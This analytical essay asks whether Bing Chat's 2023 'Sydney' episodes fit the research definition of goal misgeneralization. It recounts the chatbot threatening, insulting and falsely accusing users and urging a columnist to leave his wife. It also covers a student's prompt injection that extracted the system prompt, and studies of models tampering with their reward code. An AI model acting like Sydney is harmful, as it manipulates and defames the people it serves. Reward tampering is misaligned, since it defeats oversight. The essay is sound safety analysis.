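# Was Bing Chat's "Sydney" behaviour in 2023 a case of goal misgeneralization?

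## What Bing Chat did in early 2023

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. It answered questions using a language model from the AI company OpenAI and Bing's search results. Within ten days of the launch, users and journalists had published conversations in which the chatbot threatened and insulted people, told a married columnist that it loved him, and said that a student who had uncovered its hidden instructions had harmed it. It often did so under the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chat mode.

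Microsoft plainly did not intend any of this, but a system can depart from its makers' intentions in several ways. One is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for an unintended goal that also fitted its training. To judge whether this happened with Sydney, we need to know how such a system produces its text and how good the evidence is for what Sydney wrote.

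### How the chatbot produced its replies

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word (strictly, word fragment) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) quotes OpenAI's example that a model might learn to complete the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___". Over billions of sentences, the model picks up grammar, facts about the world and different voices. The Verge's *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) points out that the collection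 includes moody teenage blog posts and science fiction about rogue AI. A model can therefore write a resentful machine character after pretraining alone.

A pretrained model may well continue a question with another question. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, mainly of two kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces answers, people judge them, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* compares this to teaching a dog to sit by giving it treats. OpenAI has said that human reviewers fine-tuned ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022, but the model inside Bing Chat may not have had the same training.

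After training, the model's parameters stay fixed until the developer installs a new version, but the input text changes from one reply to the next. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the company's safety measures, the model received the user's latest message, the recent conversation history, the top search results, and a system prompt. The system prompt, which Microsoft's staff called the metaprompt, is a block of hidden instructions that precedes every conversation.

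The conversation history included the model's own earlier replies. After an angry reply, the most likely continuation may have been more anger, because the text now read like a quarrel. The model's input also included search results, so a question about a person could bring in that person's posts about Bing Chat, or a newspaper's coverage of its mistakes. Apart from what it found through search, the chatbot carried nothing over from one session to the next.

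Microsoft also ran classifiers, separate models that sort text into categories, on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. When a classifier flagged a reply, the system could withhold it, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search.

### From the launch to the cap on conversations

On 7 February Microsoft (2023) opened a limited preview with a waiting list and promised to extend it to millions of people in the following weeks. It presented chat as a way to get help with complicated searches, such as planning a trip or deciding which television to buy. Microsoft said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, and by April it was naming GPT-4 among the technologies behind the product. In November 2022, a user in India had already complained on a forum about the behaviour of an earlier preview. Willison (2024) includes that complaint in *Notes from Bing Chat*,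 with his dated list of the main articles from the launch period.

By 10 February the technology press was reporting that a user had got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. On 14 February Fortune published *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023). That evening Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked with the chatbot for two hours. On 15 February the chatbot quarrelled at length with an Associated Press reporter, and Microsoft published a review of the first week. On 16 February Roose published his conversation, and Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a recording of the chatbot making a threat.

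The next day, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and its reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) gives the date as 17 February. Microsoft said in its post *The new Bing & Edge* that it set the limits because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model.

Microsoft soon loosened the cap. On 21 February it allowed six turns a session and 60 a day (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*). It raised the daily limit to 100 turns on 24 February, then allowed ten a session and 120 a day from 8 March (Digital Trends, 2023). The limits then rose to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). Microsoft removed the waiting list on 4 May (Microsoft, 2023) and raised the limits to 30 turns a session and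 300 a day on 1 June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

When Microsoft first loosened its restrictions, it also planned to let users choose the tone of the chat. *The new Bing and Edge* announced three settings: Precise, for short answers close to search; Creative, for longer and chattier ones; and Balanced, in between. Through Creative mode, users could still reach the checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters) that Sydney came from. In July 2024 some business customers noticed that the settings had disappeared. BrittneyRobertson (2024) raised this in *Conversation Styles Missing*, a thread on a Microsoft forum, where a reply relayed the support staff's explanation that the company wanted to spare users the effort of choosing a model. Microsoft removed the switch for Creative mode on 6 August 2024, and outsiders lost that route to the checkpoint.

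### The kinds of behaviour

The published conversations show a few kinds of behaviour, and a single conversation often contains several. Calling a message a threat or an accusation describes its text and leaves open whether anything in the system was aiming at harm.

Bing Chat made its plainest threat to Lazar. "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you," it wrote, according to TIME, adding that it could expose and ruin him. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the message was then replaced by a stock apology. The apology said that the chatbot did not know how to discuss the topic and pointed to bing.com. The sequence suggests that a classifier flagged the reply only after it had begun to appear on the screen. Others can examine the threat only because Lazar happened to be recording.

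The fullest example of insults and false accusations is in an Associated Press story, which NBC DFW ran as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. The chatbot complained to the reporter about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied making those mistakes, and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. When the reporter pressed for an explanation, it compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, insulted the reporter's height, face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s.

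The next day Bing Chat responded differently, writing that it did not recall such a conversation and thought the comparison with Hitler unlikely, and apologising in case it had happened. A new session began without the text of the old one, so this need not have been evasion. The second reply shows that Bing Chat did not always become hostile when challenged about its conduct.

Declarations of love come chiefly from Roose's conversation, in which the chatbot urged him to leave his wife.

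Bing Chat was also hostile towards people who had published its rules. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, had used a prompt injection, a message worded so that the model treats it as an instruction, to make the chatbot disclose the rules in its system prompt. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine. In later conversations with other people, including The Verge's staff, Bing Chat wrote that Liu had harmed it and that it should be angry with him. When users explained that publishing such weaknesses could help make the system more secure, it accused them of lying, and it told one that it suspected a plan to attack it too. The model cannot have remembered Liu, so his name must have reached it through a search result or a user's message, and its hostility then extended to people who had only mentioned him. It also warned Marvin von Hagen, who had published the rules too.

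The claims of spying are the strangest of these incidents and perhaps the least important as evidence. Bing Chat told a member of The Verge's staff that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their laptop webcams, had seen colleagues flirting and complaining about their bosses, and could bypass their devices' security undetected. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) noted that it almost certainly could do none of this. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such cases, adds that the reporter had asked for inside gossip about Microsoft. The reply was therefore a made-up story of roughly the kind requested, which makes it poor evidence that the system brought any aim of its own to the conversation. The Verge acknowledged this and used its own exchange as an example of a user steering the chatbot towards a particular end.

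A few well-known exchanges fit none of these kinds. When one user asked how it felt about not remembering past conversations, the chatbot wrote that it was sad and scared, and asked why it had to be Bing Search. Another user asked for showings of the new *Avatar* film and ended up arguing with it about what year it was.

### The labels given at the time

Microsoft described the problem as one of tone. Its review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge* (15 February), acknowledged replies that were not "in line with our designed tone" and attributed them to long sessions and the model's tendency to answer in the tone of the question. By April the company was calling the problem "conversational drift". Mollman reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of Roose's conversation that the further a user teases the system "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets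 from reality.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was disingenuous to describe the problem as one of "tone", since the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. He seems right, because changing the chatbot's tone would not make a false accusation of murder true.

Journalists mostly described the chatbot in terms of mental illness or bad character. Pringle's headline called it "unhinged", Axios wrote of it "seeming to lose its mind", and The Verge's headline called it an emotionally manipulative liar. These phrases convey what the conversations were like to read, but they explain very little. Some coverage focused on the users instead. Dazed, a culture magazine, noted that some of the people with the strangest conversations had used exploits to get around the developers' restrictions, which is called jailbreaking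 when done deliberately. That term fits Liu, who set out to extract the rules, much better than it fits a reporter who asks a product about its mistakes.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), applied the label most relevant to goal misgeneralization, "misaligned". In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hubinger (2023) collected about a dozen examples and remarked on how bad the fine-tuning appeared to be. Many of the failures seemed to him new, or worse than ChatGPT's. He did not claim to know why, but he offered what he called the scary hypothesis that Bing Chat might use a larger pretrained model, and that failures that look like the pursuit of an aim might be harder to train out of larger models.

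Hubinger used "misaligned" to mean out of line with what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. The label is clearly correct in that sense, but it is very broad. Careless fine-tuning, a badly chosen character and an unintended goal would all make a system misaligned, and only the last involves goal misgeneralization. His remark about fine-tuning suggests the first of these causes. The hypothesis about larger models comes closer to a claim about goals, but it concerns how hard such failures are to remove, not how training would have produced them.

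Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot". In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Karnofsky asked whether Bing Chat's behaviour showed the first signs of the dangers he had been writing about, and answered "yes and no".

### What the record is worth

Nearly all of this evidence comes from screenshots, recordings and press reports that people published because they were striking. Forgery is probably a smaller worry than this selection. The Verge warned that nobody could confirm every conversation, but its own staff had recorded similar ones, and Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, recreated the dispute about the year by asking about a different film. Hubinger could not be certain that all his examples were real either, but he used only cases with screenshots and thought their repetitive style would be hard for a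 person to fake. The evidence is enough to establish that Bing Chat wrote such things to a number of unconnected people.

It is hard to tell how often it did so, because published accounts took examples from one another, and retelling a case adds no evidence. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #1*, a roundup of the week's events, drew on Hubinger's post for its examples. Karnofsky, who had no access to the chatbot and was relying on tweets and articles, referred his readers to Mowshowitz for a list. Newspapers and magazines also retold one another's cases. Someone who read five accounts of Sydney in February 2023 may well have read about the same few conversations each time.

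Microsoft wrote that it was changing Bing Chat daily during the preview, and The Verge suspected that the company was removing triggers for unpleasant replies as people discovered them. Two conversations a week apart may therefore have involved different instructions, filters or models. The same question could also get different answers on the same day, because models of this kind usually choose each word partly at random. Failing to reproduce an exchange is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen.

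Measuring how often Bing Chat was hostile would require a count of hostile replies in a random sample of conversations. Microsoft was able to make one, but the figures it released during the preview measure other things. Its review of the first week reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". Microsoft did not say how many people had rated anything, and the figure covers answers in general, including summaries on the search page, so it is weak evidence about chat. A good rating also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Many people enjoyed the outbursts, according to The Verge's headline, and some may have given a thumbs up because they were amused.

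The other figure concerns the length of conversations. When it introduced the cap, Microsoft reported that only about 1% of chat conversations had 50 or more messages and that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns. Without a total, the percentage doesn't show how many long conversations there were; 1% of a million would be ten thousand. It may also leave out some of the conversations that Microsoft thought risky. The company had located the trouble in sessions of 15 or more questions, but if it counted both sides' messages, 50 messages make 25 turns, and the 1% would exclude conversations of 15 to 24 turns. A few days later Microsoft said that long sessions had confused the model in "a handful of cases", without explaining how it had counted them. Length is also an uncertain guide to hostility, since the Associated Press found that the chatbot grew defensive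 after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes.

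## What counts as goal misgeneralization

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Only the coin earned a reward, and it was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

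The network could still play the game well, and the reward had been correct. But during training, going right had earned as much reward as getting the coin. Bing Chat's conversations have no coin or final score, so judging them requires a definition that doesn't depend on games.

### A definition for any learning system

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term for any system that learns. They describe training as a search for a function that turns inputs into suitable outputs. For a chatbot, the function turns the text so far into a reply. They write the function as f_θ, where θ is one setting of the model's parameters. A scoring function, s, measures how well f_θ does on the training data.

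Misgeneralization becomes possible when two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both do well on the training data but behave differently on the data the system encounters later. Training can produce either one, depending on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and on inductive biases, the tendency of a model and its training method to favour some solutions over others.

In one of their examples, an assistant learns to book flights for a customer, Alice, from her past choices. It multiplies a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 or 0) by three weights, then picks the flight with the highest total. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. She once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. Her weights give these flights totals of −10, −12 and −13. The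 weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights, give them 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights pick the flight Alice took, and both also predict her other recorded choice. An assistant that had learned the second set would therefore match all its training data, but would book her the most expensive flight when offered several non-stop night flights.

To call this a failure of goals, we need to say what the system can do and what it is aiming at. Shah and colleagues define both by performance. They provisionally define a model as *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there quickly, relative to training it from scratch. Tuning might involve rewording the prompt or training the model further on a little data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without any tuning.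 Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. The flight assistant qualifies, because changing three numbers would make it book as Alice wishes.

The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, or to desire anything.

Shah and colleagues also set three requirements for their examples:

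- Misgeneralization: the model's training should make it behave well in the training setting, and it should then behave badly in use, with no further training in between.
- Robust capabilities: the model should have clear capabilities that it visibly keeps in use, despite the bad behaviour.
- Attributable goal: there should be some non-trivial task on which the model, in use, achieves a near-optimal score.

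### Capability failure and misspecified feedback

A system can also do badly in new conditions because it can no longer do the task. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent, a program that acts in an environment, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner program often led it through that order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they instead gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed that partner past all the obstacles and kept losing points, even though its inputs included those losses. It scored far worse than random movement would have. The agent's skill at navigating made the outcome worse, which is the main reason researchers distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure.

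Capability failures and goal misgeneralization also need different remedies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a system that predicts the results of its plans with one component and rates those results with another. Improving the predictions should reduce the system's capability failures, but if the ratings are biased, it could also make the system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

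With misspecified feedback, by contrast, the fault is in what the training rewarded or demonstrated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. Langosco and colleagues point out that behaviour caused by a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward used to train it. In principle, one could therefore tell the two apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward.

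*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a single system can have both faults. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a case in which researchers trained models in settings that rewarded small kinds of cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally the models then tampered with the code that computed their own reward. Training had rewarded the earlier cheating, and the tampering extended it to a new situation.

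It isn't obvious which part of a chatbot's training counts as the feedback. It makes more sense to look at supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, where developers try to shape the model's conduct, than at pretraining. Shah and colleagues do this when they discuss a language model trained on human preferences. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that includes quarrels and threats, so if it counted, almost any nasty reply from a language model would be a case of misspecified feedback, and the category would explain very little.

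### Whether the goal has to be inside the system

Langosco and colleagues have a narrower definition than Shah and colleagues in one respect, since it applies only to reinforcement learning. It also asks for evidence that the system is acting towards a goal at all. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a system produces. The first treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward R:

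p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ, and η_agt(R) is the plausibility of R before anyone has seen the behaviour. The sum is over all rewards under consideration. The probability under the rival explanation, p_dev(τ), has the same form but sums over "devices", which are fixed rules of behaviour that don't pursue any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

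Langosco and colleagues tested the method on a small grid. One program walked reliably to the place where the goal had been in training, and the method gave it a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. Another got stuck when it started from a new position, and its probability was about 0.07. The method separated the two failures, but the grid had only four possible moves and one candidate goal per accessible square. The researchers acknowledge that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. For a chatbot, nobody could list all the possible goals or assign each one a prior probability.

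A stricter idea predates the term "goal misgeneralization". In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. (Evan Hubinger, the first author, later collected examples from Bing Chat.) They were concerned with learned optimizers whose objective matches the training objective on past data but not everywhere. In their example, all the doors in an agent's training mazes are red. An agent that has learned to look for red things will do perfectly until it enters a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

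A system's internal structure determines whether it is an optimizer in this sense, so screenshots could not show that Bing Chat was one. Shah and colleagues treat such cases as one type of goal misgeneralization, but their definition doesn't require an internal search.

Ngo and colleagues take a middle position. They define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, as when a policy in new conditions competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one. Separately, they say a policy has an "internally represented goal" if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. This is looser than an explicit objective, because the outcomes and predictions could be implicit in a network's parameters. They are open to finding such goals in models that have only learned to predict text, but consider it an open question how much existing networks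 plan this way.

The behavioural definition is the right one for Bing Chat because outsiders have little evidence beyond its behaviour. Classifying that behaviour as goal misgeneralization would not establish whether anything in the system planned to threaten Lazar or to separate Roose from his wife.

### Three examples, one of them doubtful

Shah and colleagues' examples show how the definition applies to cases less simple than the moved coin. In Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses a point each time it runs into a monster without a shield. If it is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns no points. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters on the grid, and on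 apples once the monsters are gone.

The researchers trained some agents on games of 25 steps and tested them on games of 200. There are almost always monsters in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well. In a longer game, the agents often destroy all the monsters, but those trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They gathered fewer apples than agents trained on the full 200 steps. Training on 100 steps fixed the problem, because those agents had seen grids without monsters.

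The agents in this example caused the distribution shift themselves by succeeding, and it appeared only because the game ran longer than in training. A long conversation could be a similar shift if the training conversations were mostly short. The example also shows that goal misgeneralization can be a matter of degree, because the agents trained on short games fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present.

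The second example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it a prompt describing a computer that evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 and asks the user for the value of any unknown variable. The prompt included ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. The researchers then tested Gopher on new expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

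When an expression had one or three unknown variables, the model asked for their values and then answered. When there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a needless question first. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked "What's 6?" and correctly answered 8 after the user replied. The ten example dialogues in the prompt were consistent with the intended goal of asking only for missing values, but equally consistent with asking at least one question before answering. The prompt also said that the computer gives the value once all the variables are known, but this wasn't enough to prevent the needless questions.

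Gopher's parameters stayed the same throughout, so the examples in the prompt served as the training data. This stretches the formal definition a little, since there were no two parameter settings to choose between. But it matters for Bing Chat because it means a misgeneralized goal could come from a model's prompt as well as from its training.

The third example is the closest to Bing Chat, though Shah and colleagues list it only as a "possible" example. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT, a language model, on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes and bribing or threatening an employee. GPT-3, which lacked this fine-tuning, continued the prompt with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. Fine-tuning had evidently taught InstructGPT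 to answer questions, and it answered this one competently.

Shah and colleagues speculate that most of the fine-tuning used innocent questions. For those questions, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same reply, so the model may have learned the simpler goal. But OpenAI's researchers had reported telling the human raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the feedback was wrong and this isn't goal misgeneralization. One of the InstructGPT researchers guessed privately that raters were split on such answers, which made the rewards noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case was still unclear, and Ngo and colleagues also call it speculative.

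Outsiders had the full text of the bad answer, a published account of the training and an insider's guess, but they couldn't classify the case without a record of how the raters had marked answers to harmful questions. The lack of a similar record could also prevent them from classifying Bing Chat's behaviour, however clear its conversations are.

### Why the goal must be non-trivial

If a system has a goal whenever its behaviour can be read as serving one, then everything has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a bottle cap, which gets a perfect score on the objective of behaving like a bottle cap if that objective assigns 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to anything else. By the same reasoning, Sydney had the goal of writing exactly the messages it wrote, and the agent that got stuck when its view was upside down was competently pursuing the goal of staying where it was.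 Every capability failure would then count as goal misgeneralization, and the term would no longer distinguish one kind of failure from another.

The requirement of a near-optimal score on a non-trivial task is meant to prevent this. Shah and colleagues don't define "non-trivial", but a reasonable test is whether someone could state the goal without listing the behaviour, and whether the goal rules anything out. Langosco and colleagues tested their own explanation of CoinRun in this way. The network might have learned to go right or to go to the wall at the end of the level, so they built levels in which it could pass through that wall. It did so on all 114 occasions, which is evidence that it had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall.

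The behaviour must also score highly on the proposed goal. "Upset the user" is an intelligible goal, but a chatbot that insults a reporter one day and apologises the next does not achieve it very well. Someone who proposes this goal has to explain the apology or say in which situations the goal applies, without simply listing the situations in which the insults occurred.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, argue that a rigorous account has to define which unintended goal a system is pursuing. They think this will take more research into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. That seems right for a full account, but behaviour alone was enough to choose between two candidate goals in the CoinRun test.

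### Four conditions for Bing Chat

For Bing Chat's behaviour to count as goal misgeneralization, four things have to be true.

1. The feedback was correct. The training that was supposed to shape Bing Chat's conduct did not itself reward or demonstrate threats, insults or manipulation. Otherwise the fault was misspecified feedback.
2. The conditions changed. The behaviour appeared in situations that were rare or absent in training. If it was already common in training, the training had simply failed to produce the intended behaviour.
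3. The abilities remained. Bing Chat could still have given a helpful and accurate reply in those situations, perhaps after a small change to its prompt. Fluent abuse alone doesn't establish this, because a model can write good sentences while losing track of the task. If the ability had gone, this was a capability failure.
4. The behaviour served an identifiable goal that also fitted training. The candidate goal has to be non-trivial, the behaviour has to serve it well, and a system pursuing it in training would have scored about as well as one pursuing the intended goal.

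People can disagree about how closely the candidate goal must have fitted the training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) counts two goals as ambiguous only if exactly the same behaviour is optimal for both in every training situation. This definition is convenient for proving theorems but too strict to cover Monster Gridworld, where the training rewarded apples and never shields, and so contained the information needed to tell the goals apart.

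*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a more usable version. Let α be the share of training situations that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one, and let β be the larger share of such situations once the system is in use. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when α is close to 0 and a particular concern when β is close to 1. In CoinRun, raising α slightly, by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, made the network much better at pursuing the coin. Applying this to Bing Chat would require knowing how many of its training conversations included the kinds of challenge that later triggered the Sydney behaviour, and which replies the training favoured in them.

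## How Bing Chat was trained and instructed

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published Bing Chat's training conversations or said which replies the training favoured. Outsiders trying to judge whether the feedback was correct have had to rely on remarks by Microsoft's staff, press reports with unnamed sources, and guesses based on how the chatbot wrote. This evidence is enough to establish which model Bing Chat used, but it conflicts on how that model was trained to behave.

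### An early version of GPT-4

Two weeks after the launch, Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, described the system in *Building the New Bing*. OpenAI had shared its next GPT model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft had combined it with the search engine in a system named Prometheus. When a user asked something, the Bing Orchestrator used the model to generate a series of search queries. The model then wrote its answer from the results, with links to the pages it had used. Ribas explained the search process in some detail but didn't say how either company had taught the model to behave in conversation.

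In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat's model was GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing Chat had been using it for five weeks, which means since its launch. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023) quotes Microsoft telling preview users that they had already experienced "an early version of this powerful model".

Microsoft's confirmation that Bing Chat ran on an "early version" of GPT-4 does not establish what behavioural training the model had received by February 2023. OpenAI has said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it then spent about six months fine-tuning the model with human feedback. A copy that reached Microsoft that summer could have been a checkpoint from before the end of pretraining or just after it. OpenAI could also have sent newer, partly fine-tuned copies during the autumn.

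GPT-4 may not have written every reply. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive on the Bing team who answered many questions about the chatbot on Twitter, wrote that the system used a cheaper model as much as possible to save capacity.

Sydney predated GPT-4. Warren reports in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* that the code name belonged to a chatbot Microsoft began testing in India in late 2020. Parakhin wrote that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron, a language model Microsoft had built with the chipmaker Nvidia, and that the team had moved gradually to the current version. He also wrote that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mainly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". However, a user in India had complained about it in November 2022.

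Unnamed sources told Warren that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022. If Microsoft kept the same example conversations when it changed models, that would be a reason to think the new personality came from the new model rather than the examples, but outsiders don't know whether it kept them.

Microsoft's public statements about these tests were incomplete. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing chat in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". The tests did begin that way, but Microsoft later tested GPT-4 there too. It first denied this to the New York Times, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, and confirmed it only after the New Yorker had published an investigation. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft has said elsewhere that this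 board reviewed GPT-4, which may refer to a later stage. This does not show how Microsoft fine-tuned the model, but it is a reason not to infer much from omissions in the company's other accounts.

### What Microsoft's staff said about the training

At the launch, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering team, described how the company had tried to make the chatbot safe. She said Microsoft was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning", but she mostly talked about testing.

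Bird's team had the new model play a hostile user and hold thousands of potentially harmful conversations with Bing Chat. To sort the results, the team rewrote expert linguists' guidelines for labelling text as instructions for the model. They revised these instructions until the model's labels largely agreed with the experts', then let the model label conversations automatically. The team used the labels to find gaps in the safeguards and experimented with ways of closing them.

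Her example was a user who wanted help planning an attack on a school. Such a test checks whether the chatbot refuses requests it should refuse. It wouldn't necessarily cover a user who asks an innocent question, gets a wrong answer and objects.

Parakhin's posts suggest that the team had largely overlooked such cases. He called the hostile behaviour "a genuine surprise" and said the team had been focusing on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues. He also admitted that the model they used to attack Bing Chat was less creative than real users and "very nice by default". Such a model would have started few of the quarrels that people later had with Sydney.

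These remarks fit training that was correct but too narrow. But in an April 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Parakhin described something closer to a design. He said that Sydney's personality "wasn't by accident" and that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping it, as he had learned to do with Alice, a digital assistant made by the Russian company Yandex. He said their experiments had taught them that a chatbot should be polite but "a little bit on edge", because that draws people in.

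Parakhin's statement is the public statement most directly relevant to the first condition. If the developers wanted some edge, their examples or ratings may have encouraged a mild form of the behaviour that alarmed people in February 2023. But accusing a reporter of murder goes far beyond being a little on edge, and Parakhin didn't say whether the developers shaped the chatbot's manner through example conversations, human ratings or the system prompt.

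His memory may also be unreliable. He told the podcast that early users had complained of the chatbot "gaslighting" them, but in 2023 he wrote that there had been no such complaints. He was looking back fondly on a chatbot that had become famous, and may have been tempted to present its character as more deliberate than it was.

### What the press reported

Later in 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, OpenAI warned that users could get strange responses if Microsoft put inadequately trained versions of the technology into Bing. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI's team had worried about a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that had not been trained further. OpenAI had also warned that reducing inaccurate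 or bizarre answers would take time.

Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready* covers the warning alongside an interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella suggested that some early trouble was part of the plan, because the chatbot had to learn from real prompts that nobody could test in a laboratory.

If the Journal's sources were right, the company that made the model thought it needed more training. That could be because the model had no training of a certain kind, too little training, or bad training. The sources, as the Journal reported them, didn't say which, and they didn't say that anyone had trained the model on hostile replies.

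Some OpenAI staff later described how GPT-4 behaved before the company had finished fine-tuning it. Dave Willner told The Atlantic that the model tended to be "a bit of a mirror" and could encourage a user who was considering self-harm. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said it could come up with "crazy, manipulative things" when asked how to persuade someone to go on a date. Ratings from hundreds of human testers then reduced some of this behaviour. So GPT-4 could write manipulative material before anyone had rewarded it for that, and Sydney could have been manipulative without Microsoft teaching it to be. But these were answers to people who wanted advice, whereas Sydney manipulated the people it was talking to.

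A late-2023 New Yorker article, which drew heavily on Microsoft's side of the story, gives the most specific account of human feedback. A member of Microsoft's red team, which tries to make systems misbehave before their release, got GPT-4 to play a sexual predator talking to a child. Bird ordered new safeguards, and Microsoft used RLHF to build some of them. Hundreds of workers asked Microsoft's version of the model questions and chose the better of two slightly different answers. They made hundreds of thousands of these comparisons. One hard case was how to answer a parent's question about a twelve-year-old and condoms without also helping someone with worse motives.

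If the workers did this before February 2023, Bing Chat had been through RLHF by the time it threatened Lazar. The passage doesn't give a date. Microsoft might have added the training after the trouble in February, and its staff might have failed to distinguish between the two periods when they talked to the magazine.

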